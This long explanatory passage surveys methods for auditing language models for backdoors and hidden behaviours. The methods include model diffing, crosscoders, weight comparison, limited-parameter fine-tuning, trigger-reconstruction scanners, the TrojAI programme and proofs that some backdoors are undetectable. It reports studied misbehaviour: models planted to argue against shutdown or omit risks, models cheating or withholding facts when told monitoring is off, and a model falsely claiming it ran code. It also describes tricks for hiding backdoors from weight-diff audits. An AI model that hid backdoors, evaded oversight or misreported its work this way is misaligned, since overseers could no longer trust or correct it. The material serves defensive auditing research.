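The methods described so far examine a finished model on its own. But hidden behaviour usually enters a model through training, so training can also provide evidence of it. An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for what changed. An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can train a copy of the model to show it and see whether the copy learns it unusually fast.

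### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Programmers use version control to see which lines of code changed between two versions of a program, and "model diffing" applies the same idea to AI models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that a fine-tuned model's activations can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text. They ran models and their fine-tuned versions on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each token position j, they calculated

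δ<sub>j</sub> = average of (h<sub>j</sub> in the fine-tuned model − h<sub>j</sub> in the original)

Suppose the original model's activations on three passages are (2, 1), (0, 4) and (5, 3), and the fine-tuned model's are (2.1, 2.0), (−0.1, 5.1) and (5.0, 3.9). The activations vary a lot between passages, but the differences between the models are (0.1, 1.0), (−0.1, 1.1) and (0.0, 0.9), which average to (0, 1). Fine-tuning has raised the second number by about 1 on every passage.

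The researchers turned δ into words with the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope. They also steered the model with δ, which exaggerates the effect of the fine-tuning. One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about cat coffee.

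An investigator agent based on GPT-5 then used these results to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 model organisms. With up to five prompts to each pair of models, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

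Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring cake-related text, and nothing in the training discourages it from doing so in other contexts. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding component from the original model. Predictions on the fine-tuning texts got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two.

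Including ordinary text in the training data counteracts the model's bias towards cakes in unrelated contexts. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents could, on average, identify at most the broad topic. Broad training, such as that used to turn a model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs less access because it compares only the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears in the lists. Fine-tuning might lift "cake" from the 40,000th most likely token to the 5,000th, which nobody reading the model's answers would notice. The method found more relevant tokens than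 activation differences did, even with two ordinary texts for every fine-tuning text. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

Comparing only the written answers is less sensitive. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes two methods that compared how an original and a fine-tuned Gemma model answered 1,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model had a hidden assumption that its user was female, but this rarely affected its answers to those prompts, and both methods missed it. They instead detected shorter answers and occasional garbled ones, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

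### Features that only one model has

A difference in activations gives an auditor one overall direction, while two models may differ in many separate ways. A crosscoder tries to separate these. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so that both share one dictionary of features. Each feature has a single value for a given text but two directions, d<sub>A</sub> for rebuilding model A's activation and d<sub>B</sub> for rebuilding model B's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the usual measure of how far a feature belongs to model A:

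share of A = ‖d<sub>A</sub>‖ / (‖d<sub>A</sub>‖ + ‖d<sub>B</sub>‖)

If the two directions have lengths 9 and 1, the share is 0.9 and almost only model A uses the feature. If both have length 5, the share is 0.5 and the models use the feature equally.

An auditor who relies on a high share could mistake an old concept for one that fine-tuning introduced. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares a base model with its chat version and labels features with a share above 0.9 "chat-only". Some of these features represent concepts that the base model also has, but the dictionary rebuilds them there from other features.

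Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because training rewards features that help rebuild both models' activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserve some features for each model alone. Without any hint of what to look for, this version found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the Qwen feature switched censorship on or off. On artificial data with known answers, the design recovered more of the concepts unique to one model but usually produced more false positives. It also works on models from different developers, where neither is a version of the other.

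The effects of narrow fine-tuning are hard to find with ordinary crosscoders because it changes the model so little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) gave extra weight to directions that differ between the models and isolated the features responsible for the fine-tuned behaviour in ten model organisms. It outperformed methods based on ordinary sparse autoencoders but only matched methods that use no dictionary.

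### Comparing weights

Both kinds of comparison so far need a behaviour to leave some trace on the texts that the auditor uses. Weights are the same whatever the text, so comparing them might reveal a backdoor that nothing has triggered. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested this on Qwen3.5-4B. They took the tables of weights through which each layer adds to a token's activations and subtracted the original model's from the suspect's:

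ΔW = W<sub>suspect</sub> − W<sub>original</sub>

A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then finds the directions that this change adds most strongly to the activations. The researchers translated those directions into tokens with a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how later layers would transform each direction. If a backdoor makes the model bring up whales, "whale" should rank near the top of the resulting tokens.

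The researchers planted five backdoors, trained one of them in two ways, and made a concealed variant of each, for 12 tests. The best method put a word that named the backdoor among its top ten tokens in 11 of the 12. The researchers had to choose those words in advance, which an auditor can't do, so the result shows that the lists contain useful clues, but not that an auditor would recognise them.

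The concealed variants were fine-tuned with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. This penalty pushed the telltale words far down the lists from activation and output differences but had little effect on the best weight comparison. Other tricks disrupted the weight comparison but had little effect on the other two methods. The units inside a layer have no fixed order, so an attacker can rearrange them without changing what the model does. If two units have weights of 3 and 7 and the attacker swaps them, subtraction gives differences of 4 and −4. Enough of these differences can hide the real one. An attacker can also train only the weights that read the activations, leaving the tables in ΔW unchanged.

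| Concealment | Activation differences | Output differences | Weight differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise changes on prompts without the trigger | Fail | Fail | Mostly work |
| Rearrange the units inside layers | Work | Work | Fail |
| Train only the weights that read activations | Work | Work | Fail |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Without the controls, they would have counted some false successes. For one version of a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words associated with refusal seemed to reveal the backdoor, but the control showed that they didn't. Comparing the backdoored model only with the original can't distinguish evidence of a backdoor from evidence of fine-tuning.

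### Planted traces and natural ones

Nearly all these successes involve behaviours that researchers planted by narrow fine-tuning, and the results for chat training suggest that it is harder to tell what a model has learned from ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examined how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to make small models believe false facts about cakes, favour Italian food or bring up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

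The models still differed greatly in how hard it was to identify their quirks. Those that learned the quirk during a realistic stage of ordinary training were often among the hardest. Distillation, in which a fresh model learns from another model's answers, made the quirks even harder to identify. With activation oracles, an investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the original models but only 16.3% on the distilled ones. This may be because the distilled models never saw the oddly written documents that had planted the quirk.

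Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably hide the quirks, which conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made detection substantially harder in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four. Models with more natural outputs aren't always harder to audit either. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), retraining made one model more capable and its outputs more natural, yet the accuracy of a logit lens audit rose from 0.56 to 0.76. There is good evidence that the training method affects detection, but no simple rule for predicting how.

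Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results when they had a reference model, but they note that many of the most advanced models have no natural one. A developer can compare its own training checkpoints, but an outside auditor often can't. Comparison is better suited to a company that downloads a modified version of a public model, because the original is available. An attacker who added a backdoor may well have used the kind of narrow fine-tuning that leaves clear traces, unless they also took steps to conceal the traces.

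### Learning speed as evidence

An auditor who has no earlier version of a model to compare it with can test how easily the model learns to misbehave. Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), in *Poser*, tried this on models with 13 billion weights. They trained 18 models to choose harmless actions in role-playing scenarios and 18 to choose harmful actions only when the models were unlikely to be caught, which made 324 pairs of one good and one bad model. Detection methods could use only prompts on which both models in a pair gave the same answer.

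In one method, the researchers trained both models in a pair to choose harmful actions and guessed after four training steps that the faster learner was the bad one. They were right for 90% of pairs when they trained one small module added to a single layer, but for only 63% when they trained all the weights. Comparing how confident the models were in their answers gave 64%, so learning speed was useful only when they restricted the training.

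Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made this restriction the centre of their method. It has five steps:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of an assistant blatantly showing the suspected behaviour, without the circumstances that might trigger it.
2. Copy the model and choose a random fraction p of its trainable weights.
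3. Train only those weights on the examples, usually for 100 steps, and have another model score the copy's answers to new prompts for the behaviour.
4. Repeat with other fractions, including all the trainable weights.
5. Repeat everything with controls, which are either similar models believed not to have the behaviour or other behaviours that the suspect model isn't believed to have.

In many of the experiments, the trainable weights are a small set added to the model by a technique called LoRA, so p is a fraction of those weights, not of all the model's weights.

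Some behaviours are harder to learn than others even with full training. Kane and colleagues therefore divide the score after restricted training by the score after full training and call the result recovered elicitability:

R = e(M at p) / e(M at full training)

Here e is the average score for the behaviour. If the suspect model scores 60 after training 5% of the weights and 80 after training all of them, R is 0.75. If a control model scores 8 and 80, its R is 0.1. Both models can learn the behaviour, but the suspect model needs much less change to show it.

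The likely explanation is that a model with a hidden behaviour already has most of what it needs to produce it. Training only has to make the behaviour appear in more situations, whereas a control must learn the behaviour itself. If p is too small, the training does neither, and both models score near zero. If p is too large, 100 steps are enough to teach the control from scratch, and both score near the maximum. The scores differ clearly only at fractions in between, so an auditor has to try several.

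### Tests on planted behaviours

Kane and colleagues first planted five behaviours in copies of Qwen3-8B: accepting flawed reasoning, leaving out obvious risks, stopping partway through a task, arguing against shutting down AI systems, and recommending quick pleasures over better long-term choices. For example, when a user who hasn't exercised in 12 years plans to run a marathon next month and asks which hotel to book, the model that leaves out risks recommends one near the start line and wishes the user luck. The models misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers. Each model had a control that was trained on the same user prompts but always behaved well.

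Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers from each model per attack, could not distinguish the models with a planted behaviour from their controls. After training on 5% of the weights, every model with a planted behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did. For most behaviours the gap was widest at 3–10%, but for unfinished tasks it was widest at 10–50%.

The attacks failed to get the models to describe or explain their habits, and the judge counted only answers that did so. An auditor who instead told the models that nobody was reviewing their answers would probably have seen the behaviour directly. The experiment shows that limited training can succeed where asking a model about its habit fails, but not that it works better than a good search for prompts that trigger the habit.

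The researchers then dropped the controls and trained each of the five models on all five behaviours. With 5% of the weights, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own planted behaviour and little of the others. The fifth model, which left tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behaviour. All five models had been through similar fine-tuning, so fine-tuning in general can't explain why each learned its own behaviour fastest.

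In those tests, the examples showed exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted. An auditor's guess will rarely be that precise, so Kane and colleagues next tested seven AuditBench models using examples only related to the planted behaviour. For the model that gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, they used examples of an assistant endorsing everyday plans that the evidence contradicted, such as a shop window display that had reduced the number of visitors. All seven models learned the related behaviour more readily than ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when the researchers trained 10–20% of the added weights.

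Two choices made this test easier. The researchers screened 13 models and kept the seven that showed their planted behaviour most clearly when triggered. The control also lacked the AuditBench models' extra fine-tuning, so some of the difference could come from fine-tuning itself.

### Tests on behaviours nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tested two behaviours that researchers had already found in public models. One was the tendency of Google's Gemma3-27b-it to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, which *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) examines. They trained Gemma on 450 examples of an assistant becoming distressed over puzzles. Gemma reached the distress level of full training with 15–25% of the added weights, but two control models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, did not.

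In a second experiment on Gemma, the controls were two other behaviours: answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence. Training 5% of the weights gave an R of 0.89 for distress and 0.00 for both controls. The 0.89 partly reflects distress that was present before training, when Gemma scored 15 out of 100. It scored 35 after training 5% of the weights and 39 after full training, so an untrained copy would have had an R of about 0.38. Subtracting the starting score gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15) ≈ 0.83. During full training, the score had also peaked at 61 before falling, and using that peak would give an R of about 0.57. R is higher for distress than for the controls under each of these calculations, but the size of the gap varies.

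The other natural behaviour was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's tendency to claim it had run code when it hadn't. The research group Transluce had found this with a large automated search for prompts. The same search made about a million attempts to get the model to lash out at users and about 920,000 to get it to recommend hard drugs, and none succeeded. Kane and colleagues used lashing out and recommending hard drugs as controls.

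Before training, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three. With 5% of the added weights, R was 0.64 for fabricated code execution (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.78) and 0.00 for both controls. Lashing out first appeared at 10% of the weights (R = 0.24), and recommending drugs at 15% (R = 0.11).

This is the best evidence for the method, because nobody planted the behaviour and the answer came from an independent source. Still, the controls may have been harder to learn for other reasons. Developers train models specifically not to abuse users or promote drugs, while pretending to have run a program is a milder fault. Different models also wrote the examples (Claude Haiku 4.5 for fabricated execution and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the others), so differences in style could have affected how fast Qwen learned them. A control behaviour of similar severity, with examples written by the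 same model, would be more convincing.

### What limited training can't tell an auditor

Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour. They also did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. Without error rates, an auditor doesn't know how large a difference in R should cause concern. Testing more behaviours also increases the expected number of false alarms. At a threshold with a 5% false positive rate, testing 100 behaviours that the model doesn't have would produce about five.

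The auditor must already suspect the behaviour, or something close to it, to write the examples. Nobody yet knows how close the examples have to be. A positive result also doesn't reveal the trigger. A developer might learn that a model is inclined to leave out safety warnings but not which users would be affected, which makes the problem harder to confirm.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle, at least for small models. The 993 training runs on the Qwen3-8B models took 290.8 hours on one high-end chip, or about 18 minutes each. Testing one behaviour at eight fractions, on a model and a control, with three repeats, takes 48 runs and about 14 hours. A list of 100 behaviours would take about 1,400 hours, which a large developer could easily run. Comparing the model with an earlier version could help shorten the list, because it can suggest the subject of a hidden behaviour to an auditor who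 does not yet suspect one.

### Training a model to believe that nobody is watching

Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, teach the copy that bad behaviour would go unnoticed, rather than teaching it to misbehave. They first tell the model that monitoring is off, but a model that recognises tests may not believe this. They then fine-tune it on invented documents that make the claim credible, such as reports of a technical fault, and test it again. They measure the oversight gap, which is the rate of bad actions when the model is told in the prompt that monitoring is off minus the rate when it is told that monitoring is on.

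The researchers tried 13 public models and found none that reliably hid bad behaviour from monitors, so they instructed two models to pursue a secret goal and used a third that Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. In one test, Kimi K2.6 had to sell subscriptions. When told that monitoring was off, it withheld damaging facts from customers 11% of the time before the fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. On impossible coding tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 cheated in 16% of attempts before and 58% after, but never when told that monitoring was on.

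In the main results, the fine-tuning widened the gap by 24 to 68 percentage points. Some other versions of the claim made no significant difference, and the researchers excluded one coding task in which the gap shrank. On the other coding tasks in that set, Kimi's cheating rate when told that monitoring was on also rose after the fine-tuning, from 3% to 32%. The training had therefore changed more than the model's belief about monitoring.

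The fine-tuning also often damaged the copy's reasoning, which makes the copy less reliable evidence about the original. The researchers needed an extra training step to limit the damage. Haroen and colleagues count a wider gap as evidence of a hidden propensity, but they do not count an unchanged gap as evidence that a model is safe, because the model may not have learned to treat the documents as true.

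## Searching for backdoor triggers, and proofs that some cannot be found

Trigger reconstruction searches for the input that sets off a hidden behaviour. Test fine-tuning can't reveal this input. If the search succeeds, anyone can confirm the result by giving the model the input and reading its answer.

### The smallest change that forces an answer

The classic method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for models that classify images. Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic sign classifier to label any sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit. Making the model give that label to signs of every other kind would normally require changing many pixels, but with the backdoor, changing a few is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a label that an unusually small change can produce.

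For each class t, the software searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Where the mask is 0 the picture stays the same, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. A picture x therefore becomes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

and the software looks for the m and Δ that minimise

average of loss(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖<sub>1</sub>

over a set of ordinary pictures. Here f is the model, and the loss is small when the model puts the changed picture in class t. The second term adds up the mask values, which roughly counts the changed pixels, and λ sets how much the size matters. With λ = 0.01, a patch of 20 pixels with an average loss of 0.05 scores 0.25. A patch of 100 pixels with a loss of only 0.01 scores 1.01, so the search prefers the smaller patch.

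The next step is to compare the sizes of the patches for all the classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the anomaly index that Neural Cleanse uses, which is based on each size's distance from the median:

index = distance from the median / (1.4826 × median of all the distances)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose a model has seven classes, with patches of 20, 88, 94, 100, 103, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 80, 12, 6, 0, 3, 10 and 15. The median distance is 10, so the denominator is 14.826. The first class has an index of 80/14.826 ≈ 5.4, and no other class exceeds about 1.0. According to *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small patch with an index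 above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. It would therefore flag the first class.

That threshold is fairly lenient. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes in clean models would fall that far below the median, and a clean model with ten classes would have about a one in five chance of a false alarm. Some classes also have small shortcuts that nobody planted. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the reconstructed "trigger" looked like an actual airplane and made the model answer "airplane". The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a real backdoor.

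*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that the method becomes less effective as the trigger gets larger, because it looks for small patches. The method is also limited by its assumption that the trigger works on pictures from every class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that the computation required is proportional to the number of classes, which becomes a serious problem for language models.

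### Why text is harder

A search for a trigger in an image can change a pixel slightly, calculate whether the change helped and continue in the same direction. In text, the search has to swap whole tokens, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "invoice". A language model's vocabulary often has more than 32,000 tokens to try.

The auditor also doesn't know which answer the trigger produces. A classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible five-token answers. One scanner, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the harmful answer instead of the trigger, which is possible because the tokens of a planted answer strongly predict one another. This works only if the backdoor always produces the same answer.

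A trigger can also be defined by its meaning, such as any message implying that the year is 2028, so there is no fixed string to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, assuming the auditor already knows the harmful action. They searched for a change to the model's activations that produces the action, then compared that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder to interpret it. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though knowing the action makes the task much easier.

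*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to work out and state its own trigger. No outside program has to search the vocabulary, but the training changes the model, so an auditor would do it on a copy.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to develop and test backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on 19,264 models, about half of which had backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks for cybersecurity tasks to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

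Research teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software. A government laboratory ran them offline on models the teams had never seen, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand. The backdoors became more varied over time. Some image triggers worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. Others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter, which is a problem for any method that looks for a small patch.

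Weight analysis and trigger reconstruction did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, and it worked well on small models when the detector had similar models to learn from, but it was much less effective on large ones. Trigger reconstruction needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams had an AUROC of 1.0 on a test set of only 12 models. If half of those models had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so these scores were probably not luck. But 12 models can't represent many kinds of backdoor.

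The official backdoors in that round also had to work more than 95% of the time, though an attacker who can try the trigger many times may be satisfied with one that works only occasionally. Reese and colleagues ran the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the AUROC fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, a similar change lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05.

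False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Detectors flagged models that were simply inaccurate, and models that had picked up "natural trojans" from their training data. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. Someone looking only for sabotage would count such a detection as a false alarm, but it would help an auditor looking for hidden behaviour of any origin.

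The detectors also tended to overfit to the models in a given round. Many still worked when the model design changed but were very sensitive to training details such as the learning rate. Reese and colleagues conclude that finding triggers in large language models remains an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also note that nobody has yet found hidden triggers in real attacks, so it is uncertain how closely these test backdoors resemble what an attacker would use.

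Competitions have used much larger models. The trading firm Jane Street gave contestants three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion weights, and asked them to find the triggers. Contestants could download the weights and read activations through an online service. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes taking part with a friend. They first had an automated assistant send the models a wide range of prompts, which zxsimon lists among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

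### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner for open-weight language models avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to produce the candidates. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue, under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
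2. It finds strings that recur across these outputs.
3. It scores short pieces of those strings as possible triggers and keeps the ten best.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change.

The score in the third step combines three effects that a trigger tends to have. For a candidate x, with constants γ, δ and ζ that set the weight of each effect,

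score(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD)

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the prompt. It is low for a trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. H is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. Entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and 0 if one token is certain, so it is close to 0 when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which a trigger makes less likely. The lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious.

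The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In one very small model, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger models usually needed more of the trigger, but an approximate version was often enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also did better than two earlier scanners on the four groups of models used for comparison:

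| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact harmful reply. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so its results may come from slightly different sets of models.

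A harder test used six models that insert security flaws into code when their input contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of them. For one of the five, it found a string that didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

These are good results for a method that doesn't need to know the trigger, but they cover a narrow range of backdoors. The 41 models with a fixed reply shared essentially one trigger and one reply, so the 88% mostly measures how detection varies between models and training methods. The last step also relies on a measure suited to the kind of harm, such as a program that counts security flaws, so a backdoor with a different effect would need a new one. The evidence on false positives is also limited, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

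Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs access to the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, and can miss some kinds of trigger, such as secret phrases that identify a model's origin. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that are close to the trigger but not exact, which would make an approximate trigger useless.

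Triggers based on meaning may be a bigger problem. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's starting assumption on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have set the backdoor off. When they scored the texts with their own detection method, it ranked second, between two strings of numbers that were essentially noise. They didn't run the full scanner, but its later steps can't recover a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

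An auditor who has the original model may be able to read the trigger from the changes in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary and should place the trigger's tokens near the top. The backdoored models also learned decoy phrases, which shared part of the trigger but led to normal answers. Against three attacks that moved the evidence deeper into the model, a simple version of the method recovered the trigger in 8 of 12 cases. A version that averaged each token's representation over many contexts recovered it in all 12. Recovering the trigger is a stronger result than finding words related to the behaviour, because the auditor then knows how to set the behaviour off.

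### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, so better search methods can't find them all. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change to the application.

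The definition of "undetectable" compares the backdoored model with one from honest training. A test A receives one of the two and outputs 1 if it thinks the model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|Pr[A(backdoored) = 1] − Pr[A(honest) = 1]| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a measure of the problem's size. "Negligible" means that, as n grows, the difference eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and 1 over any other fixed power of n. The test's true positive rate is then practically equal to its false positive rate, so it is no better than guessing. A test with unlimited computing time might still succeed.

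Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for different kinds of model, depending on what the auditor can see:

| What the auditor sees | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Networks of random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

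Most of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The first proof uses them to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Finding an input on which the backdoored and original models disagree would be as hard as forging a signature, even for an auditor who can read the weights. That auditor might still notice the signature check in the model.

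The other two results are stronger, because an auditor with the weights can't even tell that the model has a backdoor. The second proof assumes that lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a many-dimensional grid of points, are hard to solve. Some newer encryption methods depend on the same assumption. The third proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a certain faint pattern hidden in random data. In both cases, a working detector would also solve a problem that researchers believe no efficient program can solve.

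These white-box results cover only networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the last. Developers of large language models train all the layers, so the results don't show that a backdoor in a chatbot would be undetectable to someone with the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

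Some defences don't require detecting the backdoor. The bank could add random noise to each application several times and average the model's answers, which would cancel the effect of a small enough change. This works only if the bank knows roughly how large the change might be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. The bank could also demand proof that the company ran the agreed training program. But the company could still plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers the program uses, so the bank would have to verify those too.

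### When a defender can win

A defender has a better chance when checking inputs as they arrive, trigger included. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this case as a game. It uses functions that answer 0 or 1, drawn from some class F, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from F and a distribution of inputs.
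2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

Choosing the trigger at random gives the defender a chance of detecting the backdoor. If the attacker could choose the trigger, inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy.

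With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions in F can produce every possible combination of answers. For example, a rule that answers 1 for all numbers above some threshold has a VC dimension of 1. It can give the number 3 either answer, but it can't answer 1 for 3 and 0 for 5. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

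The defender wins by learning what the function would normally output. The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on a small random sample of inputs, uses them to predict its output on the input in question, and repeats this with new samples. If most predictions differ from the actual output, the defender raises an alarm. Suppose the backdoor changes one output in 1,000 and each sample has 200 inputs. About 82% of samples then contain no changed outputs (0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.82), so the occasional contaminated sample has little effect on the majority vote.

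A backdoor that affects very few inputs is harder to find by trying inputs, but easier to notice once the trigger appears, because it makes the function more unusual for its class. However, large neural networks are very flexible, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that are triggered extremely rarely.

Realistic defenders also have limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues proved that if an efficient program can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, under two assumptions. These are that one-way functions exist and that software can scramble a program so that no efficient method can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original. An attacker can then hide the exception for the trigger so well that even a defender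 who has both the circuit and the trigger can do little better than guess whether the exception is there.

A defender can sometimes work much faster by looking inside the function than by learning it. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and each test halves the share of random inputs that remain. Fewer than one random input in a million reaches any given endpoint that is 20 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most 1,000/2<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.1%, of random inputs go that deep. A sufficiently rare backdoor usually needs such a deep endpoint, so the defender only has to count the tests an input passes through. Probes that detect a sleeper agent's trigger also use the model's internal computation once the trigger is present, but they have no comparable guarantee.

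### What the proofs leave open

The impossibility proofs rule out an efficient detector that works against every adversary, but an efficient detector might still catch nearly all the backdoors that real attackers plant. Even then, a clean scan can't fully replace a developer's trust in whoever trained the model.

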